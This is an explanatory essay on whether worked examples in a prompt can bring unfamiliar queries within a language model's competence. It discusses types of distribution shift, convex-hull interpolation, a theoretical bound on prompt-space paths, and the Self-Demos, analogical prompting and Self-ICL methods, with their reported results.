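# Can in-context demonstrations bring out-of-distribution queries within a language model's competence?

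## Demonstrations, distribution shift and competence

In-context learning is a change in a language model's answers caused by worked examples in the prompt, without any change to the model itself. Each worked example, called a demonstration, consists of an input and its output. The query is the new input that follows the demonstrations and that the model has to answer. The technique is easy to use because it requires no retraining. It is much less clear whether a few well-chosen demonstrations can make a model handle a kind of query well when it otherwise handles it badly, and whether this depends on how unfamiliar the query was to the model.

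### A prompt with demonstrations in it

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights step by step until the function predicts its training text well, and then the developer freezes them. To produce an answer, ordinary software repeatedly picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the function again.

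Demonstrations are extra text in the model's input. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) give an example in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* Given the prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", the model continues with "dog", although the prompt contains no instruction to translate. The model's weights do not change. Any learning takes place in the intermediate values the model computes between prompt and answer, and it does not carry over to other prompts, so a user who later sends "chien →" alone gets no benefit from the earlier pairs.

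The prompt is (x₁, f(x₁), …, xₖ, f(xₖ), x_query), where f is the rule that maps inputs to outputs, and the model succeeds if its answer matches f(x_query). The prompt is zero-shot when k = 0 and few-shot when k is small. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, would widen the term "in-context learning" to cover any use of earlier context that improves later predictions, including following instructions, adopting a described role and working out what a pronoun refers to. An instruction such as "Translate from French to English" may have the same effect as example word pairs, so an experiment that compares demonstrations only with a bare query can make the demonstrations look more necessary than they are.

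### Three kinds of unfamiliar query

"Out-of-distribution" means unlike the model's training data. But unlike in what respect? An invented example helps here.

Suppose a town library has software that a language model can operate by writing the commands `find`, `renew` and `hold`. A reader writes "Please keep Middlemarch for me until 10 June", and the model should write `hold("Middlemarch", "10 June")`. The prompt contains two demonstrations, one of `find` and one of `renew`.

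As it stands, this query is out-of-demonstration, meaning that it differs from the available demonstrations, neither of which contains a `hold`. But the model may have seen thousands of reservation commands in training, in which case it hardly needs help. The abbreviation OOD can cause confusion here because *Self-Demos* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses it for "out-of-demonstration", not "out-of-distribution". The version of GPT-3.5 tested in that paper already got 64.5% of such tool queries exactly right with no demonstrations.

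Suppose the reader now writes the request in Manx, and the training text contained almost no Manx. The correct command is the same as before, because the rule that maps requests to commands hasn't changed. Statisticians call a change in only the inputs covariate shift (a covariate is an input variable).

In an example of task shift, the request is in English again, but the library's software is different. It requires every date as the number of days left in the year, so the right answer is `hold("Middlemarch", 204)`. Although every word of the request is familiar, the date rule is new, and a model that writes "10 June" as usual gets it wrong.

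Fixing one of these problems may not help with another. For example, an English demonstration of `hold` closes the gap between prompt and query but doesn't make the Manx any easier to read. Language models are also subject to more kinds of shift than the two described in textbooks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists new dialects, programming interfaces, laws and tools among them.

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, draw the same distinctions mathematically (they call the out-of-demonstration case "query shift") and work out how each shift affects a simplified, one-layer transformer, the network design behind large language models. They trained it on prompts whose rule is always linear, with fresh coefficients each time. In one dimension the rule is y = wx, and the trained model averages the products x·y over the demonstrations,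 divides by a constant λ and multiplies by the query. The constant is the average of x² in the training data and is stored in the weights. The average of x·y equals w times the average of x², so when the inputs are distributed as in training, dividing by λ leaves w. Given enough demonstrations, the model therefore answers correctly for a w of any size (task shift) and for a query far from the demonstrations (query shift). If the inputs are twice as large as in training (covariate shift), the average of x² is 4λ but the model still divides by λ, so every answer is four times the correct value. Larger, nonlinear transformers did better in their experiments, so this doesn't prove that covariate shift is the hard kind in general, but it does show that a claim that a model tolerates distribution shift needs to specify which kind.

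A rule can also be new to a model but come from the same distribution as its training tasks. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this case from a change in the distribution itself. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, every prompt has a new w, but as long as w comes from the same bell curve as before, the model is doing what it was trained to do. The library's dates might be a similar case, since training text contains many odd date formats and "days left in the year" could be another of the same kind.

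Tasks that were rare in training are further out of distribution, and further still are tasks outside the pretraining support, the set of inputs or tasks that had a positive probability of appearing in training. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) shows that the error on new tasks is at most the error on training-like tasks multiplied by the largest ratio between a task's probability now and its probability in training. If one task is now a thousand times more common than it was in training, the bound is at least a thousand times the error on training-like tasks. Outside the support the ratio is infinite, so the bound guarantees nothing, though this doesn't prove that the model will fail.

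### Competence as a measured quantity

Let p(q | c) be the probability that a model answers query q correctly under conditions c, which cover the model version, the instructions, the demonstrations, the sampling settings and the room allowed for reasoning. The model's competence under c is the set of queries for which p(q | c) is at least some chosen threshold τ. Demonstrations bring a query within competence if they raise p from below τ to τ or above, with everything else in c held fixed. This operational definition is more useful here than the one linguists use, in which "competence" is an underlying ability that survives tiredness, noise and other bad conditions. Under the linguists' definition, a prompt could reveal a model's competence but never change it, so the question of what demonstrations can do would be settled by definition.

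The threshold depends on the use. A score of 64.5% passes at τ = 0.6, but it is too low for a library that wants to avoid losing one reservation in three. An average over a test set also hides how errors are distributed. The same 64.5% could come from a model that is nearly perfect on two thirds of the queries and fails on the rest, or from one that is unreliable on all of them, and demonstrations would need to fix a very different problem in each case. The size of the change matters as well, because a rise from 0.89 to 0.91 crosses a threshold of 0.9 but means almost nothing.

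How strange a query looks is a poor guide to whether a model will fail on it, so competence has to be measured. Garg and colleagues trained a small transformer on linear rules in 20 dimensions and then tested it on altered prompts. With 40 demonstrations, its error on ordinary prompts was 0.0006. Tripling the coefficients of the rule raised the error to 0.028, while tripling the inputs raised it to 0.58. Both changes triple the outputs, and there was little reason to expect one to do more harm than the other. When all the demonstrations came from one corner of the input space and the query from another, which looks like a severe mismatch, the error was only 0.004.

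Two sets of queries may differ in ways that an evaluator cannot observe. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, split distribution shift into observable and unobservable parts, and argue that established corrections address only the observable part. An evaluator can match two test sets for topic and length and still miss the difference that makes the model fail.

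### What was in the training data?

For most models, nobody outside the developer can check whether a query was in the training data. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and found that training data is among the things they disclose least. None of them adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports results for.

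In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", items worded differently from a test item but whose solution also solves it. They covered all of the later-stage training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining text. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the competition problems in the CodeForces set. Standard filters combined would have removed about 11% of the CodeForces pairs and under 1% of the MBPP pairs. Duplicates also help with related items, which makes it harder to call a query new. After the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves.

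Calling a query "out-of-distribution" for a commercial model is usually an inference. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), on pitfalls in security research with language models, recommends test material from after the model's training cut-off or, failing that, a comparison of scores on either side of the cut-off, or probes for memorised passages. These checks are sensible but not conclusive, since a problem written after the cut-off can restate an older one. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) identifies no reliable general method for detecting pretraining data and uses an open model instead. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026), which presents an audit conducted from outside, acknowledges that outside evidence alone cannot prove that a developer trained on particular data. It is, if anything, harder to prove that a developer did not.

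### Four ways in which demonstrations could help

If the weights stay fixed, where could an improvement come from? There are four candidates, and the library can serve for all of them.

One way demonstrations can help is by identifying the task. The model can already write reservation commands, but a bare request might equally call for something else, such as a friendly reply. Two demonstrations make the task clear. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that replacing correct labels with random ones lowered performance only slightly, which makes sense if demonstrations mainly identify a task the model can already do. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, found the same in small models. With eight randomly labelled demonstrations, the smallest GPT-3 still scored about 10 points above chance.

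Demonstrations can also supply missing information. Even a highly skilled model couldn't deduce that this library counts the days left in the year, so the prompt has to include this. Lampinen and colleagues note that for common tasks a list of problems without solutions can already help, and that answers become strictly necessary only when the task is truly novel. The information should also be unambiguous. Suppose a demonstration turns "Renew Emma until 3 March" into `renew("Emma", 303)`. An ordinary year has 303 days left after 3 March, but 303 could also mean month 3, day 03. A model that adopts the second reading will write 610 for 10 June instead of 204. Adding a demonstration that pairs 1 March with 305 rules out this mistake. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes this danger when it calls in-context learning both a tool and a risk, because demonstrations that are too narrow can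 amplify the wrong cue.

A demonstration might also help by breaking a task into steps the model already knows. To turn 10 June into 204, a model has to find the day of the year (161), subtract it from 365 and write a command containing the result. It might manage each step but fail at the whole task. A demonstration with the steps written out, a chain of thought, could then help it succeed. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) builds a theory on this idea. In this theory, the sequence of steps need never have occurred in pretraining, as long as each step, given what precedes it, behaves as it did there. An extension allows limited departures from this condition.

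The most ambitious explanation is that the model acquired a general learning procedure in training and applies it to the demonstrations. Garg and colleagues' transformer, which was trained on 32 million random linear rules, is a clear example. On a new rule, even the best of those 32 million would have given an error of around 0.2, but with 40 demonstrations the model's error was below 0.001, so it cannot have been reusing a rule from training. Such a procedure still depends on what the demonstrations contain. When the query lay in a direction about which they carried no information, the model's output was close to zero, which is the best possible prediction in that case.

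All four mechanisms can bring a query within a model's competence, but not all of them extend what the model can do. Identification adds no ability, and a one-line instruction might have worked as well. Supplying missing information lets the model answer a query it otherwise couldn't, using skills it already has. Decomposition can let the model produce combinations it has never produced before, but only from steps it knows. Only a learning procedure could let a model apply a rule that it neither stores nor can assemble, and training limits the range over which that procedure works, as the answers that were four times too big showed.

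The four mechanisms are hard to tell apart from a model's outputs alone. When Pan and colleagues swapped the labels for arbitrary symbols, large models picked up the new mapping and improved with more demonstrations. This looks like learning, but they grant that it might be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model maps the pattern back to something from pretraining. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) examines which components of a task a model actually recovers from the demonstrations, since a correct prediction may need only some of them. Some gains come from none of the four mechanisms, since tidier output format, a copied answer or extra computation before the reply can all raise a score. Experiments need to control for such surface effects before they can show that the demonstrations taught the model anything.

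## What interpolation means for prompts

When a model answers a query badly, it may help to add intermediate demonstrations, which lie between the demonstrations already available (the seed demonstrations) and the query. The idea comes from estimating numbers. Someone who knows a town's population in 1990 and 2000 can estimate it more reliably for 1995 (interpolation) than for 2050 (extrapolation). The meaning of "between" is obvious on a timeline but not for prompts, where the usual mathematical definition is of little use.

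### The convex hull

A point lies in the convex hull of a data set if it is a weighted average of the data points, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. On a line, the hull is the stretch from the smallest value to the largest. On a flat sheet, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, count a new point as interpolated if it falls inside the hull and as extrapolated if outside. They argue that new points almost never fall inside the hull when the data has more than about 100 dimensions (numbers describing each point).

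High-dimensional shapes have nearly all their volume close to the surface. In a 100-dimensional ball, only about 0.003% of the volume lies within 90% of the radius from the center, so almost every random point sits near the edge and sticks out past the others in some direction. For points scattered evenly through a d-dimensional ball, Balestriero and colleagues give a threshold of 2^(d/2)/d points, below which a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull and above which it almost certainly falls inside. With d = 100, the threshold is 2^50/100, or about 11 trillion points.

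A threshold of roughly 2^(d/2) is the size a sample can reach before one of its own points is likely to fall inside the hull of the rest. Covering a new point takes a much larger sample. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) gives a threshold of about d^(d/2), which is 10^100 points in 100 dimensions. The number also depends on the shape, and a cube needs only about 2.139^d points, or 10^33. These are limits for large d, so the figures are only orders of magnitude, but the correction strengthens the original argument. A modern text corpus can contain 11 trillion tokens, or about 10^13, which is far below both figures.

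Real data behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues passed images through ResNet-18, an image-recognition network that represents each image as 512 numbers. When they kept 10 of those numbers, at least 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 30 numbers, the share dropped to 14% for handwritten digits, 1% for the photographs in ImageNet and zero for the small pictures in CIFAR.

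Image classifiers nevertheless correctly label most test images outside the hull of their training data, so hull membership doesn't determine whether a model can handle an input. The same holds for demonstrations. Garg and colleagues' small transformer stayed accurate when the query came from a different region of the input space than the demonstrations and so lay outside their hull.

### Distance and learned representations

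How far a point lies outside the hull could still matter. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) found that every test image in two standard datasets lay outside the training set's hull, but not very far outside. For CIFAR-10, the farthest was about 3,500 units away, roughly a quarter of the hull's diameter. Randomly shuffling the pixels of all the images made the distances orders of magnitude larger. Yousefzadeh therefore separates moderate extrapolation, which stays within the scope of the training set, from extrapolation beyond that scope. In the second case, a network trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles may confidently label a handwritten digit as a cat.

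Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied to Balestriero and colleagues that they had looked for the hull in the wrong space. For example, any point between two others on a circular arc is off the straight line that joins them, and so outside their hull, but its angle is between theirs. Bonnasse-Gahot trained small image classifiers with 128 neurons in the last hidden layer, then used a second network to compress their activity into a few numbers. Four or eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and most test images lay inside the training hull in that compressed space.

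Compression can create the appearance of interpolation. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight compression methods to the corners of a high-dimensional cube. No corner lies in the convex hull of the others, but the flattened pictures didn't preserve this property. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check makes it likely that the compressed space kept what the classifier needs, but it doesn't prove that straight lines in that space are meaningful.

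A further test by Bonnasse-Gahot avoids the dispute by using 16 numbers per image instead of eight, so that about half of the test images fell inside the hull. Distance to the nearest training image predicted accuracy much more reliably than hull membership did. The model usually answered correctly on images just outside the hull but close to a training image, while images inside the hull but far from any training image were at risk of a wrong answer.

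Interpolation is hard to define for prompts because there is no agreed way to measure the distance between them. For example, adding "not" to an instruction barely changes its wording but reverses its meaning.

### Between inputs, between tasks and between prompts

Suppose the library's demonstrations cover reservations until 1 March and 31 August, and the query is for a reservation until 10 June, which lies between them. Under the rule that counts the days left in the year, the demonstrated answers are 305 and 122, and the right answer for 10 June, 204, also lies between them. Interpolation works here because the rule is smooth. If the library moved every date that fell on a Sunday to the following Monday, the neighbouring dates would not reveal the exception.

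Interpolating between tasks means finding a rule that lies between two others. For y = 2x and y = 4x, an obvious candidate is y = 3x, and regression experiments have tested whether small transformers can interpolate this way. The midpoint between `find` and `renew` is harder to define.

Interpolation can mean mixing data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) treats blends of training distributions as interpolation and allows negative weights for extrapolation. If reservations make up 20% of requests at one library and 60% at another, every blend of the two has between 20% and 60%. Weights of 1.5 on the second library and −0.5 on the first extrapolate to 80%. Weights of 2.5 and −1.5 give 120%, which no real distribution can have. Blending data also differs from blending rules, since a half-and-half mixture of prompts for y = 2x and y = 4x contains no prompt for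 y = 3x.

The remaining possibility is to treat the whole prompt as a single point. This fits how a language model works, because its input is the entire prompt and not the query alone. Adding a demonstration changes the prompt but not the query. For example, a request in Manx is still in Manx after three English demonstrations. Demonstrations may move the prompt as a whole closer to something the model handles well, or further away, since a page of worked examples in Manx could be rarer in training text than a single Manx sentence. On this view, whether an intermediate demonstration helps depends on where it moves the prompt.

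### A bound along a path between prompts

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, turned this picture into a theorem in March 2026. They write z for a prompt, M for the trained model and M* for an ideal model that performs the task correctly. The loss is the gap between their outputs, ℓ(z) = |M(z) − M*(z)|. D₀ is the set of prompts covered by pretraining. For a prompt z outside D₀, the informal version of the theorem is:

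ℓ(z) ≤ O(κ^(L²)) × (the worst loss on any prompt in D₀)

The O(·) omits constant factors. The number κ, which is greater than 1, measures the degree of shift between the new prompt and pretraining. L measures how fast the loss can change along a path from the new prompt to a pretraining prompt. If the path could end at any of several pretraining prompts, the theorem uses the one that gives the smallest L.

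In the formal version in the paper's appendix, κ is 4 divided by the share of the path that lies inside D₀. If pretraining covers half the path, κ is 8, and if it covers a hundredth, κ is 400. L is the maximum slope of the loss multiplied by the length of the path, so a prompt can have a high L because the loss is steep or because the prompt is far away.

The proof starts by drawing a straight line from a pretraining prompt z′ to the new prompt z. Each point on the line is a prompt z′ + t(z − z′), where t runs from 0 at z′ to 1 at z. The loss is defined over the whole space of prompts, but along this line it depends only on t and can be plotted as a curve. The proof assumes that this curve is Lipschitz, meaning there is a limit to how steep it can be.

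Next, Tong and colleagues replace the curve with a polynomial. A Bernstein polynomial of degree n smoothly blends a curve's heights at n + 1 evenly spaced positions. If the curve's slope is at most L, the polynomial differs from it by at most L/(2√n) anywhere on the interval, a limit that shrinks as the degree rises.

They make this replacement because a polynomial of low degree can't stay small over a good part of an interval and then grow without limit on the rest. By the Remez inequality, if a polynomial of degree n stays below some height on part of an interval, then on the whole interval it stays below that height times (4 × the whole length / the part's length)^n. Here the part is the stretch inside D₀, where the loss is no worse than in pretraining, so the multiplier is κ^n.

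Putting the pieces together gives:

ℓ(z) ≤ κ^n × (worst loss on D₀) + (1 + κ^n) × L/(2√n)

The degree n can be chosen freely. A higher degree reduces the error of the polynomial fit but increases κ^n. Tong and colleagues set n to L², rounded up, which gives the exponent in the theorem. The multiplier in the bound therefore grows very quickly with steepness. With κ = 8, going from L = 1 to L = 2 raises it from 8 to 4,096.

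### Additions with more and more digits

To test the bound, Tong and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. They trained one on 20,000 separate six-digit additions and another on the same additions joined into one long text, a weaker form of training. They left the third unchanged. They then gave all three 350 new prompts with additions of six to ten digits.

For numbers about six digits long, the separately trained version was the most accurate and the untouched one the least, in line with how much useful training each had received. As the numbers grew longer, the gap narrowed until all three versions had similarly low accuracy. Tong and colleagues interpret this as the regime where L dominates, so that good performance on pretraining-like prompts no longer helps.

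The result fits the theorem but is weak evidence for it. Any three models whose accuracy falls towards zero will end up close together, whatever the cause. Longer sums also have more digits and carries to get right, and errors accumulating over those steps would produce the same pattern. The experiment varied the training and the length of the sums, but it didn't vary the quality of the demonstrations or measure L.

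### How much the bound guarantees

A low upper bound on error guarantees that the model does well, but with a high one the model may do well or badly. A steep path therefore can't explain a failure by itself, and a drop in accuracy doesn't show that the path was steep.

The bound is also very loose. Suppose the worst loss in pretraining is 0.01, pretraining covers half the path and L = 2. The informal theorem, ignoring its hidden constants, gives 4,096 × 0.01, or about 41. The formal version adds a term, (1 + κ^n)/2, which brings the total to about 2,089. Because κ is at least 4 and n at least 1, this term is at least 2.5 even for a model with no loss on its pretraining prompts. If loss runs from 0 to 1, the formal bound is therefore uninformative, because it always exceeds the maximum loss.

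A simpler argument gives a better guarantee from the same assumption about slope. If the loss starts at no more than 0.01 and can rise by at most 2 along the path, it ends at no more than 2.01. This direct bound, the worst pretraining loss plus L, is tighter than the polynomial one for every choice of n, and it requires pretraining to cover only the start of the path. The exponential form therefore comes from the proof technique and is no reason to believe that real errors grow exponentially as queries become less familiar. The direct bound does still depend on pretraining performance, distance and slope.

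Text consists of separate tokens, so no prompt lies 40% of the way from "March" to "June". Tong and colleagues therefore draw their line through the space of embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. They add blank padding tokens so that prompts of different lengths can be compared. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (Marro, Evangelista and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this approach. It reports that models such as Llama 3 and Gemma treated vectors interpolated between two real tokens as meaningful inputs, distinct from both tokens, even though no text corresponds to those vectors.

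But the proof also needs pretraining prompts to cover a positive length of the line. Marro and colleagues point out that the embeddings of real tokens form a finite set. There are therefore only finitely many prompts of limited length, and finitely many points cover none of the line's length. The assumption can hold only if we count a neighbourhood around each pretraining prompt as covered and assume that the model's loss is low throughout it.

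For large transformers, guaranteed upper limits on L have so far either reduced accuracy or been astronomically large. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 145 million parameters under a guaranteed limit on how strongly the output can react to the input. With the limit below 10, the model predicted 21.2% of tokens in internet text correctly, against 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the limit rise to 10^264, although the model's actual internal values stayed small, far from this worst case. The limit covers every possible input, whereas Tong and colleagues need only the slope along one path, which could be far lower. Tong and colleagues don't calculate that slope for any of their test prompts, so their theorem has not yet given a number for a real query.

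### What would lower L

Each point on the path is a whole prompt, and the model never receives the ones in the middle. An intermediate demonstration is part of the prompt at the far end, not a separate point on the path, so adding one changes where the path ends and how steeply the loss changes along it. To lower L, the demonstration has to bring the whole prompt closer to prompts the model already handles, or make the loss less sensitive to small changes in the prompt, without making the other quantity worse.

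Tong and colleagues connect steepness with ambiguity. Given "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris, USA →", a model could reasonably continue with either the capital or the largest city. Swapping a single demonstration may change the answer, so a small move in prompt space can produce a large change in loss. The demonstrations "Australia → Sydney, Turkey → Istanbul" rule out the capital, which makes the answer more stable.

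They tested this on two Qwen models by asking for the sport associated with a country. The larger model, with 235 billion parameters, answered 20% of queries correctly when given eight ambiguous demonstrations and 60% when given eight that clearly identified the rule. When asked to name a person associated with a company, it scored 65% and 85%. More demonstrations didn't always help, since it had scored 94% on the company task with only two demonstrations that identified the rule.

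These scores show that demonstrations that identify the rule help, but not that they do so by flattening the loss. In an experiment that comes closer to measuring a slope, Tong and colleagues gave the larger Qwen model three-digit additions and calculated how sensitive its output was to changes in the operator symbols. When they replaced every plus sign with a multiplication sign but kept the sums as answers, the sensitivity was high at first and fell as they added demonstrations, up to 50. When the wrong symbols varied from one demonstration to the next, the sensitivity rose instead. So consistent demonstrations can make a model less sensitive to a misleading part of the prompt, and inconsistent ones can make it more sensitive. However, this is the slope of the output with respect to the symbols, not the L of the theorem.

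Placing a demonstration between the seeds and the query guarantees none of this. Suppose the only seed turns "Renew Emma until 3 March" into `renew("Emma", 303)`, and the query is a request to keep *Middlemarch* until 10 June. As before, 303 could be a count of days or a month and a day. A natural intermediate demonstration would be a request to keep *Emma* until 3 March, with the answer `hold("Emma", 303)`. It shares its date with the seed and its command with the query, but it is consistent with both readings of 303. The demonstration that pairs 1 March with 305 rules out the month-and-day reading, even though 1 March is further from 10 June than the seed's date is.

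## Generating examples between known cases and the new query

If nobody has written a demonstration that lies between the seed examples and the query, the model can write one. Several prompting methods from 2023 and 2024 do this, and Self-Demos (He et al.) takes interpolation most literally. It describes the method as taking a query "from OOD to ID". Here OOD means out-of-demonstration and ID means in-demonstration, so the claim is about the gap between the query and the examples in the prompt, not about the model's training.

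### The four steps of Self-Demos

He and colleagues illustrate the method with a map tool that has three functions: `DISTANCE` measures how far apart two places are, `SEARCH` finds places near a position, and `ROUTE` plans a route. A user asks how to drive from Big Ben to Tower Bridge and then on to the London Eye, which requires `ROUTE`, but the three seed demonstrations use only `DISTANCE` and `SEARCH`.

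Every step uses the same model, M. In the formulas, q is the query, p₁ to p₄ are fixed instructions, and ‖ joins pieces of text. For tools, every prompt also contains the tool's specification, which lists its functions and their parameters.

The first step produces a short statement u of what the query requires:

u = M(p₁ ‖ q)

For the map query, u specifies `ROUTE` as the function to call. Across the tool tests, u averaged 3.4 tokens, so it was usually little more than a function name.

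In the second step, the model writes N new demonstrations:

D_gen = {d₁, …, d_N} = M(p₂ ‖ q, u, D_seed)

He and colleagues set N to 5 and generated each demonstration in a separate call, so that an error in one couldn't spread to the next. A typical result is a question about how to get from Beijing to Shanghai, with the answer `ROUTE(start="Beijing", target="Shanghai")`. The cities come from a seed and the function is the one the query needs, so in this sense the demonstration lies between the seed and the query. The formula contains the query, q, but the prompt for tools leaves it out. The model receives only the specification, the seeds and the function name from the first step, and it writes an ordinary example of that function. The prompt for mathematics does include the query.

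The third step selects the best K demonstrations according to a checklist C:

D_topK = M(p₃ ‖ D_gen, C, K)

For tools, the checklist covers syntax, parameter names, parameter values and whether the function can solve the example. For instance, the model should reject `ROUTE(position="Beijing", target="Shanghai")` because `position` is a parameter of `SEARCH`, not `ROUTE`. Keeping two demonstrations worked better than keeping one or three.

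Finally, the model answers the query with the seeds and the selected demonstrations in the prompt:

r = M(p₄ ‖ D_seed ∪ D_topK, q)

The correct response is `ROUTE(start="Big Ben", target="Tower Bridge")` followed by `ROUTE(start="Tower Bridge", target="London Eye")`. The procedure takes eight model calls, compared with one for ordinary few-shot prompting.

### Results with GPT-3.5

He and colleagues ran most of their tests on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. They built OOD-Toolset, a test set of 1,057 queries for about 300 tools. Each query comes with three seed demonstrations that use the same tool but not the functions the query needs. They also used two mathematics benchmarks. For GSM8K, a set of school word problems, they wrote seeds unlike any of the test problems. For MATH, a set of high school competition problems, they took seeds of the same difficulty from other subjects.

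On OOD-Toolset, GPT-3.5 got 64.5% of queries exactly right with no demonstrations, 71.9% with the seeds and 75.1% with Self-Demos. The seeds account for 7.4 of the 10.6 points gained, even though they never show the right function. The generated demonstrations add 3.2 points, or about 34 queries, a difference small enough to need a statistical check. This is a net gain, because some queries that the model got right with the seeds alone went wrong with Self-Demos. Compared with the seeds alone, Self-Demos also raised accuracy from 76.2% to 78.2% on GSM8K and from 35.1% to 37.9% on MATH.

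Most of this gain seems to depend on the first step, in which the model works out which function the query calls for. Without that step, accuracy on the tool queries was 72.9%, one point above the seeds alone. Skipping the selection step lowered accuracy less, to 74.1%, and accuracy was 74.3% when the model criticised and revised its demonstrations instead of selecting among them. The ablations don't include a prompt with the seeds and the output of the first step but no generated demonstrations. If such a prompt also scored about 75%, the generated demonstrations would be contributing very little.

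Self-Demos cost $4.81 per thousand queries at the prices of the time, against $0.54 for using the seeds alone. Reusing the computation for repeated parts of the prompt reduced the cost of Self-Demos to $2.84. Having GPT-3.5 answer each query five times from the seeds alone and taking a majority vote cost $2.71 and scored 72.5%, while ten votes scored 72.2%. Just spending more is therefore unlikely to have produced the same gain, but voting is a weak comparison because its answers were too short to include reasoning. Each was about 23 tokens long, while Self-Demos generated about 324 tokens per query. A fairer comparison would let the model reason at similar length with only the seeds in the prompt.

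He et al. also sorted the errors by hand. Self-Demos got about 263 tool queries wrong, and in about 140 of them the generated demonstrations were both relevant and correct. Two rival methods made about as many errors of this kind, but Self-Demos outperformed them because it produced fewer irrelevant or incorrect demonstrations. Even if perfect demonstrations had fixed all the other errors, accuracy would have reached only about 87%.

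A small test with GPT-4 gave similar results. On 200 of the tool queries, GPT-4 scored 76.5% with the seeds and 80.5% with Self-Demos. GPT-3.5 did only slightly better with demonstrations written by GPT-4 (76.5%) than with those it generated itself (75.5%), a difference of two queries.

### Did the queries come within the model's competence?

Adding a `ROUTE` example to the prompt turns an out-of-demonstration query into an in-demonstration one by definition, even if every answer stays wrong. The important measure is how many queries the model can answer with the example that it couldn't answer without it.

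GPT-3.5 answered 64.5% of the queries correctly from the specification alone, without demonstrations. He et al. had the model always pick the most probable token, so its answers barely vary between runs. The score therefore means that roughly two thirds of the queries were already within its competence, not that it had a two-in-three chance on each. Seeds and generated demonstrations together brought about one more query in ten within its competence, with the generated ones accounting for about one query in thirty.

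It is also doubtful that the queries were out-of-distribution. He and colleagues chose tool use because they thought it less likely than public benchmarks to have appeared in training. But they took their cases from ToolAlpaca, a collection that GPT-3.5 had generated, and cleaned them up by hand. Much of the test is therefore text that the tested model, or a closely related one, was likely to write.

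A more basic limit is that a model must already be able to use `ROUTE` to write a correct `ROUTE` demonstration. Everything in a generated demonstration comes from the prompt or the model's weights, so it can't add information that both lack. If neither the seeds nor the documentation mentioned that the library counts the days left in the year, the model would generate something like `hold("Emma", "3 March")`, and the final prompt would contain an example of the mistake the model needs to avoid.

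Generated demonstrations can still help in a more modest way, by letting the model settle the format on a simple case first. For example, planning one route between two cities is easier than planning two in the right order. Of the four mechanisms by which demonstrations could help, this fits identification or decomposition. However, even relevant demonstrations don't reliably help models use tools. *GenTool* (2025) reports that they lowered the scores of several GPT models on nearly every measure, and that GPT-3.5's scores fell the most.

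### What the alternatives require

Self-Demos needs a few seed demonstrations to start from. Two earlier methods need only the query and a description of the task.

Analogical prompting uses a single prompt to have a model recall a few relevant problems, solve them and then solve the one it was given. In one example from *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* (Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an airline sets aside three steak and three fish meals for a crew of six, and GPT-3.5 has to find the probability that both pilots get fish. It first wrote a problem about drawing two red balls from a bag with five red and three blue ones, and solved it as 5/8 × 4/7. It then solved the original problem the same way, as 3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5. For competitive programming problems, the model also writes a short tutorial on the relevant algorithm before the examples. Adding the tutorial raised GPT-3.5's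 first-attempt success rate from 13% to 15%.

In *Self-ICL*, the model writes new inputs that resemble the query, answers each one separately with no demonstrations, and then uses these pairs as demonstrations for the real query. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested this method on 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks that were difficult for models at the time. With a version of InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-3.5, average accuracy rose from 50.8% to 53.9%. The effect ranged from a gain of 18.8 points on following directions to a loss of 22 points on questions about schedules. If a generated input closely resembles the query but has a wrong answer, the model may copy that answer, so the prompt asks for "diverse" and "creative" inputs. Copying can't fully explain the loss on schedules, because three real demonstrations also did much worse there than none.

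Where a library of labelled examples exists, software can retrieve the ones most similar to the query. He and colleagues compared all these approaches on GPT-3.5, taking some of the mathematics scores from Yasunaga and colleagues:

| Method | Needed besides the query and task description | OOD-Toolset | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | nothing | 64.5% | 75.0% | 33.0% |
| Analogical prompting | nothing | 67.8% | 77.8% | 37.3% |
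| Self-ICL | nothing | 67.0% | 76.6% | 34.6% |
| Seeds alone | a few demonstrations | 71.9% | 76.2% | 35.1% |
| Analogical prompting with seeds | a few demonstrations | 71.1% | 75.7% | 36.3% |
| Self-ICL with seeds | a few demonstrations | 71.5% | 78.0% | 37.9% |
| Self-Demos | a few demonstrations | 75.1% | 78.2% | 37.9% |
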